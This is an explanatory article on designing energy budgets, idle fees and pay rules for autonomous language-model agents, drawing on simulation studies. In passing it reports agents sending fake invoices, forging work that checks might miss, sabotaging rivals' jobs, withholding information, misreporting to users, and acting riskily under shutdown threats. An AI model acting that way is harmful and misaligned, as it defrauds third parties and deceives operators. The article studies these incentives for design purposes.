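# Designing incentives that keep autonomous AI agents productive without encouraging harm

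## What an energy budget is and what the designer must balance

An energy budget is a limited balance that an AI agent uses up by thinking, acting or simply staying in operation, and refills by earning or trading. The "energy" may be points in a simulation, units of computation or money. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools over many steps, such as reading files, running programs or sending messages, and uses the results to choose what to do next. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its incentives. When the balance reaches zero, the agent stops, or is deactivated. Deactivation is final in some designs, while others let the agent start again once somebody refills the balance.

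Operators give agents an energy budget for two reasons. Computation costs money, so somebody has to cap it. A balance that rises with useful work also acts as an incentive, meaning a rule that makes one action serve the agent's goal better than another. But a rule meant to reward work can also reward theft or the appearance of work.

### One agent over three days

In an invented example, an accounting firm runs an agent that matches each invoice in a daily batch to a payment. The agent starts with 20 units of energy. Each day the firm deducts 5 units, called upkeep, whatever the agent does. Attempting the batch uses another 4 units for computation. If a separate program that the agent cannot alter confirms the matches, the firm gives the agent 12 units.

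| Day | What happens | Start | Upkeep | Attempt | Pay | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The batch passes the check | 20 | −5 | −4 | +12 | 23 |
| 2 | The agent misreads a currency and the batch fails | 23 | −5 | −4 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | Half the invoices are missing, so the agent leaves the batch alone | 14 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Two more days without work would take the balance to 4 and then to zero.

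Whether the attempt on day 2 was a mistake depends on its expected value, the average result over many attempts, found by multiplying each outcome by its chance and adding the results. Suppose the agent gets half its batches right. It then earns an average of 6 units per attempt, half of 12, and spends 4, for a net gain of 2. Upkeep doesn't affect the comparison because the firm deducts it on idle days too. Trying therefore beats idling by 2 units a day, but the agent still runs out of energy because 2 units don't cover the upkeep of 5. With these numbers, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success is above one in three, but the agent needs a chance of three in four to keep its balance steady. An agent whose chance falls between those two figures will eventually shut down even if it makes the better choice every day.

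Real experiments keep the same books. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents in a simulated world and updated each balance daily. In simplified form, their rule is:

new balance = old balance − (cost per call × number of calls) − upkeep + pay for checked work + energy received − energy given

Each agent began with 38 units and spent 3 a day on upkeep and 0.08 on each call, meaning one request to the language model. The balance could not fall below zero, and an agent that reached zero could no longer participate. Agents competed for three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. An agent that earned nothing and made no calls would run out on day 13 of 25. In the twelve main worlds, agents made about 23 calls each per day, which added nearly 2 units to their daily spending. At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would run out on about day 8.

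In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents spend energy on every piece of text they generate, and a failed job earns nothing to offset it. An agent that sits a day out loses a flat 10 units. This is a charge for idling rather than upkeep, because only idle agents lose it. An agent at zero can return if another agent donates energy. The experimenters use "survival" strictly as an analogy and don't suggest that the agents are alive.

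### Where the idea comes from

Energy budgets for simulated agents are older than language models. In their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described Sugarscape, a computer model in which creatures move about a grid where sugar grows. The simplest version, according to American University's notes on the model, has 400 creatures. At each step, a creature looks a fixed distance in four directions, moves to the nearest free cell with the most sugar, takes the sugar there and burns between 1 and 4 units, depending on its metabolism. A creature that runs out of sugar dies, and the program removes it.

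A creature's survival depends heavily on its starting conditions. In the version documented in Duke University's *Sugarscape Leicester*, creatures start with 5 to 25 units. Without finding any sugar, a creature that starts with 5 units and burns 4 a step dies on the second step, while one that starts with 25 and burns 1 lasts until the twenty-fifth. Creatures born where sugar is scarce are likely to starve unless they have both a large initial store and long sight, according to the textbook account in Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*. Similarly, an AI agent may reach a zero balance because it is a bad agent, but the cause may equally be that there were too few jobs or that the operator set the prices wrong.

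Sugarscape's creatures follow fixed rules, so they cannot refuse to eat, forge sugar or talk a neighbour out of its store. The choice of incentives becomes a design problem with language models because they can try anything their tools allow. Masumori and Ikegami put language models into a world of this type in their 2025 paper, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*

The idea of an energy budget also comes from the cost of running language models. Companies charge for these models by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, and counts as output the internal reasoning that some models produce but never show. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a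 job costs $4, plus the cost of what it reads. These costs add up when agents run all day. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents. An energy budget can represent such costs in points or state them directly in dollars.

### Four ways it goes wrong

The simplest failure is for an agent to do nothing. AI Daily Digest (2026) described a trial with real money in which one model slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

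An agent may also use energy on work that gives the operator nothing usable, and low energy use per run can hide this. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, had agents repair and build computer models of electrical converters, and checked every result on a separate machine. One AI model used less energy per run than any other configuration in their comparison, but it passed only 8 of 111 repair runs. When they included the failed runs, the energy used per solved task was about 25 times that of a typical run. Without the separate check, an operator comparing only energy per run would have picked that model as the most efficient.

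Harm here means damage to anyone other than the agent, whether or not the agent profits. For example, another model in the real-money trial sent fake invoices to strangers. This kind of harm can look like initiative in an activity log, and if a victim pays, it also looks like success in the agent's balance.

The fourth failure is an agent that uses up its budget before finishing. Li and colleagues first capped each run at 115,000 output tokens. One locally run model, asked to build a converter model from a specification, passed 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of those runs, it left the empty template unchanged because it had used up its tokens before writing anything. When the researchers doubled the cap, the same model passed 32 of 62 runs.

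The tight cap was also the expensive one. If p is the chance that a run succeeds, the expected cost of one solved task is

cost of a passing run + ((1 − p) / p) × cost of a failing run

When the pass rate p is 1 in 48, there are 47 failed runs for every success. A passing run used about 163 kilojoules of electricity and a failing one about 167, so the total was roughly 8,000 kilojoules per solved task. Doubling the cap cut that figure by a factor of at least eight. A cap that is too low for one model may be ample for another. A cloud model passed all 12 of its runs on three of these building tasks under the original cap and never used more than half of it. A language model has no access to its token count unless the surrounding software reports it, so an agent can reach the cap without warning. When the experimenters added a running count to two of the tasks, the pass rate did not change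 significantly, but the share of runs that hit the cap fell from 10 in 24 to 2 in 16.

The remedies for these failures can conflict. A larger allowance helps an agent finish, but it also lets every hopeless run use more energy. Stiff penalties for harm make doing nothing look safe. Pressure against idleness can push an agent into fraud, and the accounting firm's figures show how easily. Suppose the agent can invent matching payments using 1 unit of computation, and the checking program misses the forgery one time in three. Forgery then yields 4 − 1 = 3 units on average, compared with 2 for honest work. Higher upkeep would not change this ranking, because it uses the same energy in either case, but it would leave the agent less time to wait for a more rewarding honest job. A better check, a penalty for forgery, or a higher success rate on real work can change the ranking.

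### What doing nothing costs, and when it is right

Upkeep drains an idle agent's energy budget. The accounting agent, starting from 20 units, would reach zero after four idle days. Upkeep need not be arbitrary, since machines use electricity even while they wait. The device that Li and colleagues used drew about 15 watts while waiting and 36 while generating text, so an hour of waiting used about two-fifths as much electricity as an hour of work.

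The operator's loss is usually larger and does not appear in the agent's balance. The invoices stay unmatched, and the firm has paid for capacity it did not use. Other people and agents may also lose, such as a payroll clerk who has to wait for the reconciled accounts. In *The Energy Society*, an agent at zero energy depends entirely on a donor, and when the experimenters told each agent to maximise its own energy, no agent donated any. The two largest models shut down in every run of that setting and stayed off.

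Still, an agent should not attempt every job. Some jobs have a negative expected value. With a one-in-four chance of success, the accounting agent loses an average of one unit per attempt. In *The Energy Society*'s competitive setting, the largest model attempted a job in 86% of its choices, earned back only 0.38 units for each unit it spent, and lasted about 5 of 30 days. Another agent may also already be working on a job. Hansen and colleagues split the reward when several agents solved the same problem, so a second solution added nothing to the group's income, yet agents in that setting doubled up on a job about 13 times per run.

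Other jobs are impossible. In some of the converter tasks, no controller settings could meet the specification, and the correct answer was to say so. An operator who rewards only finished settings gives the agent a reason to submit wrong ones instead. Some jobs can only succeed by hurting someone, and refusing them is the useful response. A count of idle days doesn't distinguish any of these cases from a plain failure to work. To tell them apart, an operator has to record which jobs were available to the agent that day and the reason it gave for declining.

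### Closed worlds and open ones

How much we can learn about a real deployment from an experiment depends on the experiment's setting. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. It classifies these economies by their origin and their boundary with the human economy. Somebody may build the economy deliberately, or it may arise spontaneously as many people adopt agents. The boundary may be open, so that money and problems can pass through it, or closed.

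The two simulated societies above are deliberate and closed. They allow the cleanest comparisons, because experimenters can hold the jobs and starting conditions fixed, change one rule and run the simulation again. They are also the furthest from practice, since the jobs are quiz questions or security puzzles with known answers, and no outsider loses anything when an agent fails or cheats. The work by Li and colleagues is a little closer to practice, with real electricity and engineering tasks but simulated converters. Trials with real money are deliberate and open. They can reveal harms that no experimenter thought to simulate, such as the fake invoices, but with only a handful of runs, experimenters cannot tell which rule caused them.

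Ordinary commercial use is open, and mostly nobody planned it as an economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect agent economies to develop this way by default. The evidence from such use consists of spending figures and incident reports, in which nothing is held constant. Failures also spread furthest in this kind of economy. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the sudden market collapse known as the "flash crash" of 2010, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that a similar event among AI agents could spill over into the wider economy. The remaining combination, spontaneous and closed, is mostly hypothetical, though they allow that practical obstacles to trade between people and agents might produce some of it.

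They do not recommend sealing agents off completely, since an economy with no outlet to the human one would be useless. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents as partial insulation. How open the whole economy becomes depends on the choices of many parties, but each operator controls whether its own agent's energy converts into money and which outside accounts the agent's tools can reach.

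## Set what thinking costs and state the goal

Anyone who sets up an energy budget has to decide how much energy thinking uses and tell the agents what to aim for. *The Energy Society* is useful for studying both choices because Hansen and colleagues built one small economy and reran it on the same jobs, changing one setting at a time.

### Five models, twelve jobs a day

Each of the five agents runs on a different language model. A model's size is its number of parameters, in billions, where parameters are the numerical values the model learns in training. Gemma4-E4B (Gemma), Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (Nemotron) and Qwen3.5-4B (Qwen-4B) have size 4, Qwen3-8B (Qwen-8B) has size 8, and Qwen3.5-9B (Qwen-9B) has size 9. All five are small by current standards, since the largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters.

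A run lasts 30 simulated days. Each day the program offers 12 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects: four easy ones worth 200 units of energy, four medium ones worth 500 and four hard ones worth 800. Only correct answers earn energy, and two agents that solve the same medium question split the reward, getting 250 each.

Each day begins with a discussion in which every agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself. Each agent then chooses one action without seeing the others' choices. It can attempt a job, idle for the flat fee of 10, or give energy to another agent, including one that has run out and needs a gift to restart. Agents see a job's question before they choose, but they see the answer options only after committing to the job. They can also see their own last ten days and the other agents' sizes, balances and recent actions.

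Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times under each of two goals. The runs used the same five seeds, which fix the random draw of jobs, so a difference between two versions cannot come from one getting easier questions.

### The price of a token

Each time an agent calls its model, it pays

C = k × T × S^a

where T is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, S is the model's size, and k is a constant of 0.015 that converts tokens into energy. The exponent a sets how steeply the price rises with size. The baseline uses a = 0.5, the square root. For 2,000 tokens, a size-4 model pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 units, and a size-9 model pays 0.015 × 2,000 × 3 = 90. With a = 0, size drops out of the formula and both pay 30.

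| Exponent a | Size 4 pays for 2,000 tokens | Size 9 pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | One price for every model |
| 0.5 | 60 | 90 | *The Energy Society*'s baseline |
| 0.73 | 83 | 149 | One provider's prices for two Llama models |
| 1 | 120 | 270 | Computation per token |

The baseline exponent is lower than the costs operators usually face would imply. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so its computation per token grows in proportion to its size. This corresponds to an exponent of 1, which *Strategist* (2026) uses for its token weights. Market prices rise more slowly with size. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2026), the same formula yields an exponent of 0.73 from one provider's prices for Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives 2024 prices of 20 cents per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter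 model and 90 cents for a 70-billion-parameter one, which imply an exponent of about 0.69.

Each of those two estimates rests on a single pair of models, and the pattern doesn't hold across the market. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that even the number of parameters in use did not fully determine list prices. An operator that buys its models from a provider can avoid the problem by charging each agent what the provider charges. The formula is more useful for models the operator runs on its own machines, where an exponent close to 1 matches the amount of computation better than 0.5 does.

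*The Energy Society* also does not charge agents for reading their memories or the other agents' recommendations. Commercial providers do charge for reading, so the experiment understates what memory and discussion would cost in practice. Zhang and Shang's flat fee per call has a different flaw, because it is the same for a page of reasoning as for a one-word reply.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes many more tokens. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science and counted every token they wrote. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model in *The Energy Society*, averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right. The 397-billion-parameter model in the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. That model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so if computation per token is proportional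 to the parameters in use, its average answer took less than half as much computation as Qwen3.5-9B's.

### What an agent needs to earn

For an agent that attempts one job a day and shares it with nobody, the break-even success rate is

energy spent per day / reward for the job

When told to maximise their own energy, Nemotron used about 104 units a day and Qwen-9B about 451. They needed very different success rates.

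| Agent | Spent per day | Easy job (200) | Medium job (500) | Hard job (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 104 | 52% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen-9B | 451 | Impossible | 90% | 56% |

Qwen-9B could have answered every easy question correctly and still gone broke. Yet under the individual goal, easy jobs made up 47% of its attempts across all versions of the experiment. Its accuracy was also too low for the better-paid work. In the version with one price for all models, it solved 56% of the medium jobs it tried and 34% of the hard ones. In the baseline it earned roughly 170 units a day, well under half of what it spent.

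Answering questions took only part of that energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion, Qwen-9B's use fell to about 223 units a day. The discussion had therefore accounted for roughly half of its original use, either directly or because the recommendations gave it more to think about later. Like the accounting agent's upkeep, that energy doesn't affect whether a job is worth attempting. A medium job with a 56% chance of success is worth 280 units on average, more than the 223 that Qwen-9B used for choosing and answering combined, so attempting it could be the best choice even on a day that lost energy overall.

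Idling would not have saved it either. The idle fee was only 10 units, but an idle agent still had to pay for taking part in the discussion and for the reasoning that led it to idle. The compulsory discussion was in effect an upkeep charge, and a much larger one for the large models than for the small ones. An operator who requires agents to report or confer every day should include that cost in upkeep when working out how much the agents need to earn.

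### One price for every model

Setting a = 0 removed the size penalty and kept every agent active in every run, under both goals. All five models also earned more from jobs than they spent. Under the individual goal, Qwen-4B earned 2.76 units for each unit spent and Qwen-9B earned 1.51. The larger models were the least efficient of the five but still made a profit, which contradicts the claim in Hansen and colleagues' abstract that larger models spend more than they gain even when token prices ignore size.

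The size penalty determined which models stayed in operation, but it had almost no effect on how much the agents wrote. Dividing each agent's daily energy use by the energy charged per token gives about 10,000 tokens a day for Qwen-9B with the penalty and 10,200 without it, even though the penalty tripled the charge. For the other four agents, the two figures differ by less than 6%. The agents knew the charge because their instructions stated it.

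Operators who want shorter reasoning have more direct ways to get it. Many commercial models have an effort setting. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged about 4,700 tokens per question at medium effort and 13,300 at the highest setting, while its accuracy rose only from 86% to 90%. Its output for the whole test cost $28 at medium effort and $80 at the highest. Some models also let the operator switch off reasoning. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), switching it off cut Qwen3.8-27B's output from 234,000 tokens per run to 23,000, and its cost from $0.83 to $0.18. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B cost more per run than GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model that wrote about a tenth as much.

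A uniform price can also hide a loss from the operator. Qwen-9B earned about 230 units a day in this version, but its tokens would have cost about 460 at the baseline price. If the baseline is closer to the true cost of computation, the operator was losing money on an agent whose balance kept growing. The agents did do more work, though. Calculating from the published averages, the five together earned roughly 27,500 units per run from jobs, compared with 18,000 in the baseline. The extra work is worthwhile if the operator values it at more than the true cost of the computation, but under a uniform price the agents' accounts don't show that cost.

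Measurements across several studies don't support a general rule that larger models write more. Hansen and colleagues suggest that larger models have an intrinsic tendency to do so, and in their tests Qwen-9B wrote more than twice as much as Qwen-4B. In an older Qwen family, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found a mild rise, from 750 reasoning tokens in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 950 in a 235-billion-parameter one. On the test suite in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the same 4B and 9B models that Hansen and colleagues used wrote about 240 million and 260 million tokens, a difference of 8%, while the 27-billion-parameter model wrote only 98 million. An operator should measure how much each model writes on its own jobs before setting a price or a budget.

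### "Your own energy" or everyone's

Hansen and colleagues ran every version with two goals. In one, they told each agent to "maximize your own energy", and in the other, they told it to maximise the total energy of all the agents. The reward rules stayed the same, so rewards always went to the agents that solved the jobs.

In this table of baseline results, the first figure in each cell is for the individual goal and the second for the group goal.

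| Agent | Days active, of 30 | Runs in which it ran out, of 5 | Earned from jobs per unit spent | Actions spent idling | Actions spent donating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 30.0 / 23.8 | 0 / 2 | 1.39 / 0.71 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 29% |
| Nemotron | 30.0 / 30.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.13 / 0.91 | 1% / 0% | 0% / 3% |
| Qwen-4B | 30.0 / 28.8 | 0 / 1 | 1.42 / 0.86 | 0% / 1% | 0% / 9% |
| Qwen-8B | 14.0 / 19.2 | 5 / 5 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 10% / 9% | 0% / 13% |
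| Qwen-9B | 5.2 / 10.4 | 5 / 5 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 14% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

Under the group goal, the small agents began giving energy to the large ones to keep them running. Over the five runs, Qwen-8B received 28 gifts and Qwen-9B received 31, while no other agent received more than three. Gemma and Qwen-4B never ran out of energy under the individual goal, but after giving energy away under the group goal, Gemma ran out in two runs and Qwen-4B in one.

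Because of the rescues, the two large models together gained about ten active days per run and the small ones lost about seven. A gift also uses up the donor's action for the day, so the group attempted about 95 jobs per run instead of 107. Its income from jobs fell from roughly 18,000 units to 14,000. These totals are approximate because they come from multiplying averages over only five runs, but they suggest that the agents told to maximise the group's energy earned less for the group.

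The experimenters think the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn, but gifts to Qwen-9B worked against the goal they had. Qwen-9B earned back 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so once it had spent a gift of 100 units, the group had 36 units instead of the 100 it would have had if the donor had kept them. An outright gift of working energy can raise the group's total only if the recipient earns more than it spends. An operator could tell agents how much each possible recipient earns per unit spent, or block gifts to agents that earn less than they spend, though Hansen and colleagues tried neither.

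The earnings ratios understate how well the small agents did under the group goal, because Hansen and colleagues count a gift as spending by the donor but not as earnings by the recipient. Gemma's 0.71 therefore reflects the energy it gave away as well as its work. When the researchers removed the size penalty, no agent ran out of energy or donated any under either goal, which suggests that agents gave energy to restart one another rather than to even out their balances.

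Other models have the opposite problem with a group goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model a set of tasks that required pieces of information held by other copies. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent's instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole system. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

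To find out why o3 did so badly, Yadav and colleagues had the software answer every request automatically. o3 then reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks but had been held back because copies of itself did not share information. Its written reasoning often treated information as something to bargain with. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task, almost tripled its output. GPT-5-mini doubled its output when its instructions explicitly told it to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks at once. But the bonus made little difference to models that already cooperated well, and a similar bonus for donations in *The Energy Society* would have encouraged more of the rescues that were draining the group.

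Telling agents to help the group can also produce more help than the group needs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had three models write strategies for simple games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. In one game, the group averts a disaster if half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. The public-spirited strategies contributed in 70% to 91% of the situations tested, depending on the model. Groups did best when only about half their members used public-spirited strategies.

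Selfish instructions produced worse results in a game where every contribution benefits everyone. In groups of mostly selfish strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini, Willis and colleagues measured nearly the lowest total payoff possible. The individual goal worked better in *The Energy Society* because there were 12 jobs a day for at most five agents, so they rarely got in each other's way. An individual goal suits agents whose jobs are separate. Where agents depend on each other's information or draw on a shared resource, an operator can state a group goal. The operator should also specify which kinds of help are useful and test the instruction on the model it plans to use.

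### Discussion, memory and the supply of jobs

Removing the discussion made the large models last much longer. Under the individual goal, Qwen-8B stayed active for 27 days instead of 14, and Qwen-9B for nearly 16 instead of 5. Clashes, where several agents chose the same job on the same day, also became more common, rising from about 13 per run to 21 under the individual goal and from 9 to 21 under the group goal.

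Part of that increase came from having more agents at work. Clashes per 100 attempts still rose from about 12 to 16 under the individual goal and from 9 to 16 under the group goal. In the version without a size penalty, counting clashes per attempt removes most of the increase, leaving about 13 per 100 attempts. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy in that version cared less about avoiding each other.

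Discussion helped the agents divide up the work, but it seems to have cost more than it saved. Without it, their combined income from jobs was higher under both goals, at roughly 21,000 and 23,000 units, even though they chose far fewer hard jobs. The software could prevent clashes more cheaply by letting each agent reserve a job, which needs no discussion.

Discussion also lets agents influence their rivals. Under the individual goal, they more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, and some asked for donations. Whether shared information helps may depend on the agents' existing inclinations. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), giving agents more information about their peers tended to help in games where their individual behaviour already suited the group, but it spread freeloading in games that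 rewarded it.

When the agents' memory was removed, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of attempts under the individual goal, and from 36% to 58% under the group goal. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents use memory to judge risk, though this doesn't show that they judged it well. Under the individual goal, four of the five agents earned slightly more per unit spent without memory. Their results also varied more, and Gemma, which had always survived under that goal with memory, ran out in one run without it. An operator whose agents have small reserves may prefer the steadier results with memory, but memory did not appear to raise average earnings in these runs.

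Halving the number of jobs to six a day did surprisingly little damage. Under the individual goal, all three small agents stayed active throughout and earned more than they spent. Two of them, Nemotron and Qwen-4B, also did so under the group goal, which they had not managed in the baseline. The agents spent less energy on choosing, perhaps because they had fewer jobs to compare. But six jobs are still enough for five agents to have one each, so this version tests a shorter list of jobs more than a real shortage, in which some agents would have nothing to do.

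In the last version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that anyone who attempted it that day earned nothing. Only Qwen-8B did this, four times, and only under the individual goal. The result is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little reason to sabotage anything. Sabotage used up their action for the day, and their goal was to increase their own energy, not to have more than their rivals. It also took exactly as much energy as idling, so an agent that had already decided not to work could do damage at no extra charge. This is one of several ways an idle fee can go wrong.

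### How well the results travel

With only five runs per setting, small differences may be due to chance. Qwen-8B averaged 14 active days in the baseline, with a standard deviation of 9.5 days across runs. The modest effects of memory and the shorter job list could easily change with more runs. The gap in survival between small and large models is much more reliable, since it appeared in every baseline run under the individual goal.

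Size may not fully explain that gap. Both larger models are Qwens, while the small ones come from three different families, and no two models differ only in how much they write. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters might solve enough hard jobs to cover the cost of their tokens. The break-even formula applies to them too, but an operator has to supply its own figures for spending and success.

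Multiple-choice questions are unusually forgiving jobs. A blind guess on a hard question with ten options earns 80 units on average, and a size-4 model that guesses in 200 tokens spends only 6. Few real jobs reward guesses. The program also has the right answer to every question, so agents cannot gain from work that only looks finished. Each job ends with a single answer, so no agent can run out of energy halfway through a long task.

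The wording of the instructions may matter most. Hansen and colleagues told their agents that survival, meaning staying active, was their primary motivation. The group goal clearly contributed to the rescues, since agents with the same survival instruction and an individual goal never donated in the baseline. The survival instruction may also have contributed, but every version included it, so its separate effect was not tested. Masumori and Ikegami, by contrast, gave the agents in their simulated world no explicit survival objective.

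Threats to an agent's continued operation can also lead to harmful behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested an agent that managed a company's financial records under threat of dismissal if the company kept making losses. The paper found that leading models may take risky actions under this kind of pressure, although the agent worked properly in normal conditions. An operator can control costs without this pressure by describing the balance as a spending limit, stating the task, and leaving survival out of the instructions.

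## Charge for inaction without making harm attractive

An operator can charge an inactive agent upkeep, which the agent also pays on days it works, or an idle fee, which it pays only on days it does nothing. Both drain the funds of an agent that never works, but only the idle fee changes how much an agent gains by acting today.

### Why upkeep cancels out

An action's net payoff, v, is its average reward minus the energy it uses and any average penalty. An upkeep charge of u applies whether the agent acts or waits, so it cancels out, as it did for the accounting agent. Acting changes the balance by v − u on average and waiting changes it by −u, so acting is better whenever v is above zero. An idle fee of f applies only when the agent waits, which makes acting better whenever v is above −f. An agent that compares payoffs will then accept any average loss smaller than the fee.

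The same cancellation occurs in a scoring rule from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026). The rule deducts 0.05 points for each speaking turn. Training compares several candidate responses to the same situation, and every candidate loses the same 0.05, so the deduction has no effect on what the model learns. The rule also deducts 0.10 for leaving another agent's answerable request pending. Only some candidates incur that penalty, so it can change the model's behaviour.

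Upkeep works over a longer period because the agent risks running out, and it works only if the agent looks ahead and acts to stay in operation. The cancellation fails once an agent can't pay the next charge. Waiting then means certain deactivation, so even a bad gamble may look better.

### How a fee can buy harm

Suppose an agent can choose one action a day. A lawful job pays 500 units with a 20% chance of success and uses 120 units of computation, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 500 − 120 = −20. A harmful act gains 90 units but carries a 30% chance of a 400-unit fine, so its expected payoff is 90 − 0.3 × 400 = −30. Without an idle fee, waiting has a payoff of 0, so the agent waits.

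| Idle fee | If the lawful job is available | If there is no lawful job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Waits and loses 10 | Waits and loses 10 |
| 25 | Takes the job and loses 20 on average | Waits and loses 25 |
| 40 | Takes the job and loses 20 on average | Does the harm and loses 30 on average |

On a day without lawful work, the idle fee of 40 units makes waiting worse for the agent than the harmful act. The act still loses 30 units on average, because it gains 90 and the fine averages 120, but waiting loses 40. To deter the act, the average penalty would have to exceed the gain plus the fee, or 90 + 40 = 130 units. Each unit added to the fee raises the penalty needed by one unit.

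Idle fees are most dangerous when lawful work is scarce, because waiting may then be the only harmless choice. Work can be scarce even when the job list is full, because other agents may have claimed the suitable jobs or the remaining ones may be too hard for this agent. Output falls at such times, so an operator is most likely to consider raising the fee then.

The fee is also unnecessary on days when some lawful job has a positive net payoff, because an agent that compares payoffs will prefer that job to waiting anyway. The fee changes the agent's choice only when every available action loses energy. It can still help the operator then if a job is worth more to the operator than it pays the agent. If a success in the example is worth 700 units to the operator, an average attempt produces 140 units of value for 120 of computation, and a fee of 25 would get the agent to attempt the job. But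 raising the job's pay would do the same without making harm more attractive on days when there is no job.

Real agents don't always choose by comparing payoffs. In *GAIN* (2026), people and language models decided whether to follow a norm, break it or refer the matter to someone else. Offering people a personal gain raised the share who broke the norm from 10.9% to 20.1%, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in no more than 4% of cases. The calculation shows which way a fee pushes an agent, but an operator has to test how much the fee changes a particular model's behavior.

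*The Energy Society* can't answer that question, because Hansen and colleagues kept the fee at 10 in every version. Under the group goal, Nemotron used about 39 units a day deciding what to do, and Qwen-4B used about 74. Scarcity had no consistent effect on idling. When the experimenters halved the number of jobs under the individual goal, Qwen-8B's idling rose from 10% to 15% of its actions, while Qwen-9B's fell from 14% to none.

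Some agents act too readily even without an idle fee. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight before checking for a replacement, then told the user that no suitable seat existed. Performance tests can encourage this behavior. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls the incentive to proceed without good reason "compliance bias" and points out that an agent can score well by guessing a missing detail, while one that stops to ask scores badly or isn't counted. Such scoring works as an idle fee even if the operator never set one.

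### Make lawful work worth taking

In the example, the lawful job becomes worth attempting if it pays more than 600 units, if its chance of success rises above 24%, or if it uses less than 100 units of computation. Raising the pay to 650 gives the agent an average gain of 10 units per attempt, but raises the operator's average payment from 100 units to 130. Better tools or clearer instructions may be cheaper. If they raised the success rate to 30%, the agent would gain an average of 30 units per attempt at the original pay, and the operator would get more finished jobs.

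An agent could abuse a generous supply of jobs by creating work for itself, for instance by splitting one task into several or breaking something to repair it. The information-sharing rule discourages a similar trick by deducting 0.10 points from an agent that asks for something it already knows, the same penalty as for ignoring a request it could answer.

Better jobs also have a limited effect on harm, because they draw an agent away from a harmful act only if it must choose between the two. If it has time for both, it can do the job and then commit any harmful act that is still profitable, so the operator also needs penalties or technical barriers.

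### Pay for standby

An operator may need an agent, such as one that responds to rare equipment failures, to be ready even when it has nothing to do. The operator can pay the agent for those hours, but the conditions of the payment matter a great deal.

Suppose the accounting firm covers its agent's upkeep by paying it 5 units for each idle day. Attempting the invoices nets only 2 units on average, so the agent would do better by refusing every batch. If the firm instead pays 5 units every day, whether or not the agent works, the payment has no effect on the agent's choice, just as upkeep has none. The agent attempts the batch again, but the firm has in effect abolished upkeep. If the firm pays only on days when no batch arrives, the agent can't earn the payment by refusing work, and the firm spends 5 units for each day the agent is on standby.

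An agent could still collect standby pay by reporting that a usable batch was broken, or by starting extra copies of itself to wait for work. The operator can fix the number of standby places, use its own job records to decide whether work was available, and withhold the day's pay from an agent that turns down a suitable job. It should also occasionally send a real job to check that the agent is ready, since an agent that has stopped working looks the same as one that is waiting.

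*AIvilization v0* (2026) makes rest worthwhile in a different way. In its simulated society, work uses energy and sleep restores it, and agents that go without sleep become less efficient and may fall ill. Rest still takes time that an agent could have spent earning. An operator could copy this where a real resource recovers during a pause, such as an hourly allowance of requests to a busy database. Elsewhere, energy gained through rest is standby pay, and an agent can abuse it in the same ways.

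### Make waiting free when no job is worth doing

An operator that wants to keep an idle fee can charge it only on days when the agent leaves a worthwhile job undone. The information-sharing rule does this by penalising an agent only for requests it could have answered, which is easy to check because the software tracks which agent holds each piece of information. For ordinary jobs, the operator has to estimate each job's net payoff from the agent's past success rate, the pay and the usual computation cost. With a 20% success rate, the lawful job in the example has an estimated net payoff of −20, so the agent could decline it without paying the fee.

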